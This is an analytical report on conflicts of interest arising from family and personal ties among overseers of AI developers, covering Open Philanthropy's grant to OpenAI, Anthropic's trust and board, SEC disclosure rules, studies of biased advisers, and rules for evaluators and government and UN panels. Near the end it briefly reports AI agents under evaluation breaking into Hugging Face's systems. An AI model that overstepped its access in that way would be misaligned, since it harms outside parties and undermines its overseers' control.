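In March 2017 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. Under the arrangement, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Under the heading "Relationship disclosures", the announcement named two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy and "live in the same house as Holden". It added that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

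These facts help a reader judge the rest of the announcement. Open Philanthropy wrote that it considered OpenAI one of the two most promising organisations of its kind, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It had also discussed the grant with its advisers, but did not say whether these included Amodei and Christiano. It counted the informal relationships between the two staffs as an advantage because they would make communication easier.

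A reader could now suspect that friendship had influenced the grant, but could do little about it. Open Philanthropy did not say who had approved the money or whether anyone had stood aside from the decision. Karnofsky took the board seat as planned. If the declaration changed anything at this stage, the change happened inside the organisation, before publication.

Five months later, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such statements and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the case for a grant. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, staff who investigate grants still tell the people who approve the grants about their ties. The policy does not require investigators with ties to stand aside, and it rejects a ban on grants to people the staff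 know because a ban would exclude "some of our best chances at impact".

Internal disclosure of this kind can work well when a junior investigator reports to a senior colleague who has no tie. It offers less protection when the person with the tie runs the organisation, as Karnofsky did, because the people best placed to object work for that person.

The 2017 statement, made once at the time of the grant, also went out of date. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei and she joined OpenAI too, so the company he oversaw as a director now employed both his wife and his brother-in-law. The OECD's procedure for officials addresses this by requiring a new declaration whenever circumstances change.

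In late 2020 the Amodeis left to found Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that they had left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021, so for at least a short time one of its directors was married to a founder of its new rival. Because the other directors knew about the marriage, they could have kept sensitive papers from him or asked him to leave.

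Karnofsky's departure is weak evidence that disclosure changes behaviour. Two senior colleagues had left to start a competitor, so the other directors would have known about the conflict by then even if Open Philanthropy had published nothing. Karnofsky has since disclosed that he had a financial interest in both companies through his wife. People who read his writing about AI can now take that interest into account, but disclosing it did not reduce it.

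In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. Anthropic did not announce the appointment. When Fortune asked about it, a spokesperson confirmed his work on the policy and on "safety planning ahead of highly advanced AI systems", as Mathews and Goldman reported. The company gave his title as "member of the technical staff" and said he reported to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Its published response did not address the marriage.

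Anthropic had an obvious reason to hire him, since he had worked on AI risk for years, and he was joining the company's staff rather than an outside body that oversees it. The conflict still matters because strict safety rules can delay a profitable model, and his wife has a very valuable stake in the company. Gerut (2026) estimated in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that each founder's stake would be worth $21 billion to $30 billion at a company valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, but the pledges are not legally binding.

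Karnofsky reports to Kaplan rather than directly to his wife, but Kaplan is not a disinterested supervisor, because he is also a founder with a nearly identical stake. Press coverage made the appointment public, but there is no sign that the coverage changed Karnofsky's duties.

### What US securities law requires

Securities law did not require Anthropic to publish its executives' family relationships until it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei as president and chairperson of the board.

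Two US rules cover family ties at such companies. One, Item 401 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to disclose in its filings any family relationship among its directors and executive officers. Securities Lawyer 101's *Understanding Regulation S-K Item 401* (2026) explains that this includes relationships by blood, marriage or adoption, up to first cousins.

The other rule, Item 404, requires a company to describe any transaction of more than $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest, meaning one that would matter to investors. Related persons include directors, executive officers and large shareholders, along with their spouses, parents, children, siblings and in-laws. According to eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, a continuously updated online version of the rule, anyone who shares a home with one of these people also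 counts, unless they are a tenant or employee. The company must name the related person, explain the relationship and give the transaction's approximate value.

A listed AI developer that paid its president's husband $300,000 a year would have to report his name and pay. A company filing to sell shares for the first time must report on a longer period than one that is already listed. If it files in October 2026 and its financial year is the calendar year, it must cover the period since January 2023.

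The company must also describe how it reviews such transactions, and identify any that were not reviewed or that broke its own policy. SEC staff have said it must describe the policy even if it has no transactions to report. This requirement may be the most useful part of the rule for oversight, because outsiders learn who was responsible for reviewing a payment as well as who received it.

These rules protect investors from executives who enrich their families, so they cover only some of the ties that matter in AI oversight. They cover directors, who are overseers, so a listed developer that gave a director's brother a well-paid job would have to disclose it. Government inspectors and outside evaluators are not related persons, so the developer could hire the husband of either at any salary without disclosing it. The rules would not normally have required JPMorgan to disclose its referral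 hires either. The family definition also excludes a director's friends and any romantic partner who lives elsewhere.

The rule may soon cover fewer payments. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, has suggested raising the $120,000 threshold, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. A higher threshold would spare companies some paperwork on small payments. But a $100,000 job for a director's daughter can affect the director's judgment even if the amount is too small to matter to a large company's investors.

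### Experiments with biased advisers

The best-known evidence against disclosure comes from an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Students acting as estimators guessed how much money was in jars of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser who could examine the jars closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told some of the estimators about this conflict.

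Advisers suggested about $16.50 on average when they had no conflict of interest, about $20 when they had a hidden conflict, and about $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with $17 when the conflict was hidden, and earned less money.

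The researchers offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser may feel freer to exaggerate once the estimator has been warned. She may also expect the estimator to discount her advice, and so inflate it to compensate. In AI oversight, an evaluator who has announced that her husband works for the developer might feel that readers can now allow for any bias themselves.

Readers of an AI evaluation have a harder task than the students, who knew that the adviser wanted a high number and could subtract something from it. Even readers who know about an evaluator's marriage can't correct for a test she decided not to run.

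The coin game leaves out some things that might keep an evaluator honest. The students were strangers with no professional reputation to lose, and nobody checked the advisers' work. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found a similar pattern using house prices instead of coins. But *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reported a different result, so disclosure does not always make advisers more biased.

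Experienced readers can also fail to use a declaration. In *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues describe a randomised trial at a medical journal in which some reviewers received the authors' conflict-of-interest statements with the manuscript and others did not. Across almost 1,500 manuscripts, the two groups gave nearly identical ratings, so the statements did not make reviewers noticeably more sceptical, though the reviewers may have judged the papers on their merits, as they were supposed to.

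Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that disclosing a conflict of interest can put pressure on the person who hears it. People trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict, yet they were more likely to follow her advice, partly because refusing would have implied that they thought her dishonest. The pressure was weaker when somebody else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. An AI safety board could therefore have its ethics officer announce a member's tie and let the others vote without her in the room.

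### When disclosure prevents conflicts

Advisers in the coin game could not get rid of their conflicts. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. More of them declined when they would have to disclose it, and the advice improved as a result. They apparently liked being able to report that they had no conflict.

There is some evidence of a similar effect outside the laboratory. In 2009 Massachusetts began requiring drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, used difference-in-differences to compare doctors near the state's borders with doctors in neighbouring states. Prescriptions fell in all three drug classes they studied. The researchers thought the doctors had begun to monitor themselves more carefully.

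The Massachusetts rules also restricted gifts and meals from drug companies, so disclosure may not explain all of the change. *Effect of Physician Payment Disclosure Laws on Prescribing* (Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair, 2012), an earlier study of disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia, found little or no effect.

All these studies concern payments that the advisers or doctors could refuse. Disclosure is less likely to prevent family ties, because an AI evaluator is unlikely to end her marriage just to avoid declaring it. It might still deter a company from creating a new tie. JPMorgan's bankers would have found it much harder to hire an official's unqualified son if they had known that a public list would show his name and his father's position.

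### Incomplete and false declarations

Even companies with lawyers and auditors sometimes leave payments to relatives out of their disclosures. In January 2025 the SEC announced a settlement with Shift4, a US payments company that had not reported its payments to relatives of its executives and directors. Mayer Brown's *SEC Enforcement Reminds Companies To Disclose Related-Person Transactions With Family Members* (2025) put the total at $4.7 million over three years. One relative earned about $1.1 million a year as an ordinary employee, and another received about $280,000 to $490,000 a year in sales commissions.

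Shift4 paid a penalty of $750,000, according to Cooley PubCo, a blog on corporate law. That is about 16 percent of the payments it had failed to report. A penalty of that size may do little to deter a company that expects such omissions to go undetected most of the time.

Penalties for individuals vary widely. A US official who knowingly makes a false statement to the federal government can go to prison for up to five years, while one who files a public financial report more than 30 days late normally owes a $200 fee. The distinction is sensible because many incomplete forms are honest mistakes. Some of the judges who heard cases despite a conflict had misspelled company names, and an evaluator may not know that her brother has changed jobs.

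A private AI evaluator can make dismissal the penalty for deliberately leaving something out of a disclosure, and can withdraw or repeat the affected assessment, though it cannot imprison anyone. It should be lenient with staff who correct an omission promptly, because otherwise those who realise they have left something out will have a reason to keep quiet.

Better questions would prevent some of the mistakes. A form that asks for "relevant relationships" leaves each person to decide what is relevant. A clearer form would name the developer and ask separately about a spouse or partner, children, parents, siblings, members of the household and close friends. People should have to write "none" if they have nothing to declare, because a blank could mean either that they have no tie or that they skipped the question.

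### Protecting relatives

Publishing a tie also exposes a relative who has not sought public office. Item 404 requires a company to name the relative and report the money involved. When Shift4 later disclosed the payments it had omitted, Legal Dive could apparently identify the highest-paid relative as the chief executive's half-brother. That exposure may be fair for someone with a million-dollar job at a listed company, but it is less fair to a junior engineer whose sister tests AI models.

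A public list of overseers' relatives would also show a developer or a foreign intelligence service whom to approach. Some relatives have good reasons to keep their names or addresses private, such as having a violent former partner.

An oversight body can reduce these risks by publishing the kind of tie and how it responded, without naming the person. It might report that one of six evaluators had a close relative at the developer and took no part in the assessment. Outsiders could then ask whether the response was adequate. This does not work for very small teams. When METR sent one employee to test Anthropic's monitoring systems, even an anonymous statement about "a member of the team" would have identified that person. In such cases, an outside ethics adviser could read the full declaration and publish only an opinion on whether the evaluator should do the work.

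### Testing disclosure with and without recusal

Disclosure might improve decisions by making a conflicted person more careful, or only by leading someone else to take over the work. Most existing evidence cannot separate these effects, but an AI evaluator could do so with a fairly simple experiment.

The organisers would plant known flaws in several test models and ask evaluators, some with a real tie to the developer, to find and report them. They could decide at random whether to publish a tie, with the evaluator's consent, and whether to give her work to an equally qualified colleague, though they could not randomly assign the ties themselves. The table shows one possible set of results, measured as the share of planted flaws that appear in the final reports.

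| | Evaluator with the tie does the work | Colleague without a tie does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Tie stays confidential | 60% | 80% |
| Tie is public | 75% | 80% |

With these invented numbers, publication alone closes three-quarters of the gap between the two evaluators. If the conflicted evaluator still reported only 60 percent after publication, disclosure would be useful only for triggering recusal. If she reported 50 percent, the coin experiments would have been a good guide, and publishing a tie while letting her continue would be worse than keeping it confidential. Each model could contain many flaws, so researchers would get more data than real assessments provide, but they would still need a reasonable number of evaluators.

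Evaluators would probably behave unusually well if they knew about the experiment, so evidence from ordinary decisions would help too. Open Philanthropy could provide some, because in August 2017 it generally stopped publishing its staff's ties, though staff still declared them internally. With access to the confidential files, researchers could compare grants that involved a personal tie with other grants, before and after the change. If publication had restrained favouritism, grants to applicants with ties should have grown relative to grants to similar applicants without ties once publication stopped.

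## How well current rules cover AI safety boards, evaluators and regulators

Whether a rule covers a personal tie depends largely on whom it counts as close. A woman's live-in boyfriend counts as immediate family under the US rules for company auditors, but not as close family on the form that experts fill in for the European Union's scientific panel on AI. Government agencies that oversee AI have rules about relatives, most of which lawmakers wrote for civil servants in general. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public statements about their overseers' independence are mostly about money and employment.

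### OpenAI's board and safety committee

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay the release of a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on the committee when the company created it in May 2024. He left that September, when OpenAI declared the committee independent. His departure removed an obvious conflict of interest, since the committee reviews his own products, but it doesn't address the conflict that arises if a member is his friend or has a daughter who works for him.

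OpenAI also has a conflict-of-interest policy, which it said in March 2024 it was strengthening. Outsiders have had trouble getting access to it. Wired reported in January 2024 that the nonprofit had told the US tax authorities anyone could see its conflict-of-interest rules, but when the magazine asked for them, OpenAI replied that its policy on releasing such documents had changed.

Form 990, the tax return that large US nonprofits file each year, gives the public a little more information. Filers must report whether any director or officer has a family or business relationship with another director, officer or key employee, and whether directors have to declare their interests every year. The family disclosure would not have revealed Zilis's tie to Musk, because he had left the board before she joined it and the form's definition of family does not include two unmarried people who have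 children together.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's equivalent of a supervisory body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five "financially disinterested" members. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the Trust "is intended to operate" as a body of such people. The Trust acts through a special class of shares with no economic rights, so trustees don't profit from those shares when the company's value rises.

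Financial disinterest is a useful standard because an outsider with access to the right records could check it. But a trustee can own no shares and still be close to a founder. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first five trustees in 2023, had been Dario Amodei's colleague at OpenAI and his housemate. There is no evidence that he favored Anthropic. He left the Trust in 2024 for what is now CAISI, whose work includes testing the company's models. A ban on financial interests would not have kept him out of either job, and supporters of the competence view would say his expertise was a reason not to exclude him.

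The trust agreement determines how far the standard extends into a trustee's household. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that the agreement was not public on 7 October 2026 and that the Trust did not have to make any public filings. A trustee whose husband owns Anthropic shares is not disinterested if the agreement contains an imputation rule, but without one she might argue that she is.

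Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. This keeps the company from picking its own overseers but lets trustees pick their friends. Recent appointments suggest that the Trust has looked outside the AI industry. Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined, and Kahn (2026) reported another such appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. An economist and an astrophysicist probably have fewer friends and relatives at AI developers than Christiano did, but they also know less about how to test a model. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

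The board that the Trust helps to choose includes a brother and sister, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Before the share sale it had seven seats, according to loops. Common shareholders had elected the Amodeis, one director represented investors with preferred shares, and the Trust could fill the other four seats, one of which was vacant. Dario, as chief executive, had the casting vote in a tie. If the siblings voted together, they needed the support of only one of the other four directors, because Dario could then break the three-three tie. With the vacant seat filled, they would have needed two.

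Shareholders can also override the Trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a required stockholder supermajority that grows over time, and Mowshowitz read the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trustees. A trustee's relative on the staff may therefore have a vote on whether the trustee's decision stands.

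### Evaluators and the auditors' model

Outside evaluators mostly set their own rules. METR promises to reduce or disclose conflicts of interest, and the AI Evaluator Forum has a set of bans, but neither lists the relatives an evaluator should check.

A more general standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify how companies manage their AI systems. It builds on an older standard for certification bodies, which lists familiarity as a threat to impartiality because an auditor may trust someone she knows instead of looking for evidence. This describes influence through loyalty well, and applies to friends as well as relatives. But these certifiers review a company's procedures and do not normally test whether a particular model is dangerous.

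An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The value of those audits will depend partly on what "independent" means in practice, and financial auditing has the most detailed rules on this.

The SEC's auditor-independence rule, Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, distinguishes two groups of relatives. An auditor's "immediate family" consists of her spouse or "spousal equivalent", such as a live-in partner, and her dependants. Her "close family" also includes her parents, adult children and siblings. If she works on an audit, nobody in her immediate family may own any shares in the audited company. Her close family may work there, but not in a job that influences its accounts or financial statements.

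The rule considers the relative's job as well as how close the relative is. An auditor can stay on an audit if his sister designs the client's packaging, but has to leave if she becomes the client's chief financial officer. For a test of an AI model, the jobs that matter would include training the model, writing its safety assessment and deciding when to release it, but not managing the developer's canteen.

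The limit on shares would be harder to apply in AI because developers pay many of their staff partly in stock. If a developer's canteen manager received a few shares, his wife would be disqualified from testing its model. The SEC's rule excuses some shares that a relative gets through an employer's pay plan, but only if the auditor works outside the team auditing that employer. AI evaluators could adopt the same exception, but a wider one would be risky because the stock is often worth more than the salary.

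Two other parts of the rule address problems that came up in the judges' cases. An audit firm keeps its independence when an employee did not know about a relative's interest, as long as the firm corrects the problem promptly and has an adequate system for finding such ties. A similar provision would have met much of the Brazilian judges' objection about unknown clients. The SEC also applies a general test of whether a reasonable investor would believe the auditor could be impartial. Only this test can cover friends, because they are in neither group of relatives.

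### Evaluators who work inside a developer

An evaluator can pass every check on her first day and form a tie afterwards. This is a particular risk for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices or systems. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing indicates that the company will accept them even if its rivals do not. An evaluator who spends months among a developer's engineers will eat lunch with them and depend on them for access and explanations, and she may start to think about working there. The developer also has those months to assess her as a possible recruit.

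Financial auditors manage this risk by rotation. The lead partner on the audit of a listed US company must step down after five years and stay off that audit for another five. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and reassigns them after a limited number of years. It also forbids its staff, their spouses and their minor children to own shares in the nuclear companies on its list.

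Five years would be far too long for an embedded AI evaluator, who could see a developer release a dozen or more models in that time. METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic, lasted only three weeks, which limited the chance of friendships but also left little time to learn how the company's systems worked. An organisation that wanted longer stays could send evaluators in pairs and replace one every few months, so that one would already know the systems and the other would have had less time to make friends at the company. Embedded evaluators would also need to update their declarations during the assignment, and the form would have to ask about friendships and romances formed since it began.

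### Government agencies

CAISI's staff are federal employees, so the US recusal and cooling-off rules apply to them, with the same gaps for siblings' employers and unmarried partners. Many federal employees whose decisions affect companies also file a confidential form each year, on which they list a spouse's sources of income but not an unmarried partner's.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code mentions family as a possible source of conflicts of interest and requires civil servants to declare any conflict to senior managers, who decide how to proceed. The code does not list which relatives count, so managers can also treat a close friendship as a possible conflict. However, employees must first decide for themselves whether to declare it.

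Outside advisers can be harder to assess. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines the roles of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He sits on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK institute. The project awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, for research he leads. In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what interests the board's members had declared and what recusal arrangements had applied. The government answered that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions" and did not address declarations or recusals.

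Kahl pointed out that the government's silence does not mean there were no declarations. Keeping advisers out of grant selection is a real safeguard, although an adviser can also help decide what kind of research the fund pays for. Bengio's ties here are professional and financial, but a member whose wife ran LawZero would raise the same question, and outsiders would be even less likely to spot the connection.

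The European AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It is part of the European Commission, so its officials must follow the EU's Staff Regulations, which contain an unusually direct rule about spouses. Officials must tell the Commission if their spouse has a job. If that job is incompatible with the official's own and the official cannot undertake that the spouse will give it up within a fixed period, the Commission decides whether the official stays in the post or moves to another. Officials must also report any personal interest, including a family interest, that could impair their independence in a case, and the Commission can then take them off the case. For two years after leaving, they must report new jobs, and the Commission can forbid some of them.

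This puts most of the burden on the official rather than her husband, since the Commission has no power over his career. But the duty begins only once he has a job, so it doesn't cover the period when he is applying for one.

New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI, creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Its staff will be subject to the Public Officers Law, under which officials should not give others reasonable grounds to think that kinship affects their work. That law also bars former officials from appearing before their old agency for two years and from ever working on matters they handled themselves.

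### The EU's panel of experts

The EU's scientific panel is subject to rules on personal interests written specifically for AI oversight. The panel can have up to 60 experts, who advise the AI Office and can warn it that a model may pose a risk across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) forbids them to work for an AI provider during their two-year term, or to have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of "close family members", and update the declaration whenever those circumstances change. The European Commission publishes the declarations and can dismiss an expert who breaks these rules.

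The form narrows this broad duty. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) defines close family as a spouse or registered partner, children, stepchildren and parents. It leaves out siblings, unregistered partners and friends. An expert whose sister runs a developer's safety team should arguably still declare the relationship, because a reasonable person might doubt the expert's impartiality. But an expert who relies on this definition when filling in the form could conclude in good faith that the relationship need not be declared.

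The form covers jobs, advisory posts and research funding from the past five years. This window fits the evidence on SEC reviewers, whose bias took years to fade. But the declaration does not start a cooling-off period, so a scientist can apply to the panel the day after leaving a developer.

The risk from an expert's declared tie depends largely on the work she does. A formal warning about a model needs at least a simple majority, or 31 of 60 members, so one conflicted vote is unlikely to matter. But smaller groups do much of the detailed work. The Commission can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for a task, and a conflicted rapporteur could influence the evidence that everyone else sees. The regulation makes possible conflicts one factor in choosing people for these tasks, so an expert with a tie can be passed over, which is easy when there are dozens of others to choose from.

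### The dispute over the UN's panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who review research on AI's risks and benefits but cannot regulate anyone. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates for the panel to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so after appointment. It does not define "personal", provide for recusal or set a cooling-off period.

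The June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, but it specifically included "perceived" conflicts. The final version made disclosure compulsory but dropped the word "perceived", so a member with a harmless friendship that looks like a conflict could argue that she has nothing to report.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* attributes the vagueness to governments' failure to agree on a fuller set of principles. At the UN's scientific bodies on climate change and biodiversity, assemblies of member states decide the rules of procedure, including conflict-of-interest policies. The resolution on the AI panel did not explain who would write the panel's rules or how.

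When the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the panel for publishing its first report without its members' declarations of interest. The report listed Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders, but did not disclose how much each had given or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. Their article disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

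On 21 September 2026 the UN Scientific Panel on AI announced a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Four days later Byline Times, a British news outlet, accused the panel of having "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed". The UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest, according to Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026).

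Acknowledging a conflict does not mean admitting bias. At least one financial link between a panel member and such donors was public before the dispute. LawZero, the nonprofit founded by Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, started in 2025 with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round, and Open Philanthropy, which had funded OpenAI. The panel's own funding from the Omidyar Network Fund is also a financial link, but between institutions. Ukraine's complaint was about a state's influence. None of these links is in itself a personal tie, since a grant does not show that the donor and the recipient are relatives or close friends.

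It is unclear which way such donors would push the panel. The September brief reflected poorly on OpenAI, finding that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. But some people who put money into AI companies also fund research on catastrophic risks from AI, and might welcome such a finding. Tucker and colleagues had complained in July that the panel's emphasis on those risks mirrored the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. Anyone testing for bias should therefore look for exaggerated warnings as well as understated ones.

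In its *FAQ*, the UN publicly defended the panel by saying that members' disclosures help keep their advice impartial and independent. The process may involve more than disclosure. Kahl described the selection as a good example, in which assessors checked declarations before nomination and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal. If so, the UN did more than its resolution required. Readers of a particular brief would still need to know whether anyone had recused themselves from it.

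Tucker and colleagues compared three ways of handling declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts individual experts' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the UN's climate panel has a standing committee review confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues proposed that the AI panel publish every member's declaration and set up a committee with recusal rules. The committee matters more for personal ties because members could declare them to it in confidence.

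### The rules compared

The table summarises the main rules for each body. The rules for the US, UK, EU and New York agencies come from general laws and codes for public employees.

| Body | Recusal | Cooling-off | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Policy text withheld from Wired in 2024 | Policy text withheld from Wired in 2024 | Form 990 covers family ties among directors, officers and key employees |
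| Anthropic's Trust | Agreement not public in early October 2026 | Agreement not public in early October 2026 | No public filings required of the Trust, according to loops |
| METR | Reduces conflicts where it can | No fixed period in its trust test | Remaining conflicts go in its reports |
| CAISI | Compulsory for a spouse's financial interest without a waiver or exemption; reasonable-person test for many other ties | Generally one year for a former employer; one-year lobbying ban for senior staff | Confidential or public forms for many staff |
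| UK AI Security Institute | Managers decide | Restrictions on some later jobs, for up to two years | To managers |
| European AI Office | Commission can remove an official from a case | New jobs reported for two years; some can be forbidden | To the Commission, including a spouse's job |
| EU scientific panel | Conflicts considered when assigning tasks | None in its independence rules | Public, with updates |
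| New York's AI office | Officials must avoid the impression that kinship affects their work | Two years before the agency; permanent for matters handled | Financial statements for senior and policy staff |
| UN scientific panel | Agreed individually, by Kahl's account; no published general rule found | No published rule found | Compulsory and continuing; no published declarations in its first report |

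### An evaluator whose partner joins the developer

An invented case shows how much the differences matter. Elena and a colleague have six weeks to test a developer's new model. She lives with her partner Marco, an engineer, but they are not married or in a registered partnership. At the start of the second week, Marco applies for a job on the developer's training team. At the end of the third week, he accepts an offer that pays partly in stock, and he starts work in the eighth week.

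If Elena works for CAISI, the criminal law on financial conflicts does not cover Marco's stock because he is not her husband. The ethics regulation probably does, since he is part of her household, and she would have to consider whether a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality. If they were married, she would have had a covered relationship with the developer as soon as she knew he was seeking a job there, so her duty would have begun about two weeks earlier, even though their personal tie would be the same.

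Under the rules for the EU's scientific panel, Marco would not count as Elena's close family. She should still update her declaration under the broader test, and the Commission could give her task to another expert. If she worked for the AI Office, the rule on spouses' jobs would probably not apply to her, but she would have to report the relationship as a personal interest. In the UK, she would tell her managers and wait for their decision.

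The SEC's rule for auditors is the clearest here. Under it, Marco is a spousal equivalent, so Elena could not stay on the team once he owned stock in the developer. If he took no stock, his job would disqualify her only if it were the kind that could influence what she was checking. A job on the training team would surely qualify if she were testing a model.

METR's test would lead to much the same result, because most readers would trust Elena's findings less if they knew about Marco. But METR would have to reach that conclusion itself, perhaps with a deadline three weeks away and nobody free to replace her. A member of the UN panel would have to disclose the relationship, but the resolution provides for nothing more. If Elena were one of Anthropic's trustees and Marco joined Anthropic, it would be hard to keep calling her financially disinterested.

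The date a rule starts to apply can matter more than which relatives it lists. A rule that applied only from Marco's first day at work would not cover this test, which would have ended by then. One that applied from his acceptance would cover the last three weeks. One that applied from his application would cover five of the six weeks, if he told her he had applied.

Someone also has to review the work Elena has already done. Suppose she has completed 20 tests, eight of them since Marco applied. Her colleague could repeat those eight and check whether she dropped any planned tests in that time. This would take much less work than starting again, and nobody would have to decide whether she had been biased.

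Even if Elena recused herself, she would still know test questions that the evaluators may want to use on the developer's next model, which Marco is about to help train. Her duty of confidentiality still applies, but the evaluators could also replace the questions she has seen. The developer could keep Marco off the model under test until the results are out, so that he would lose a few weeks on one project but keep his job.
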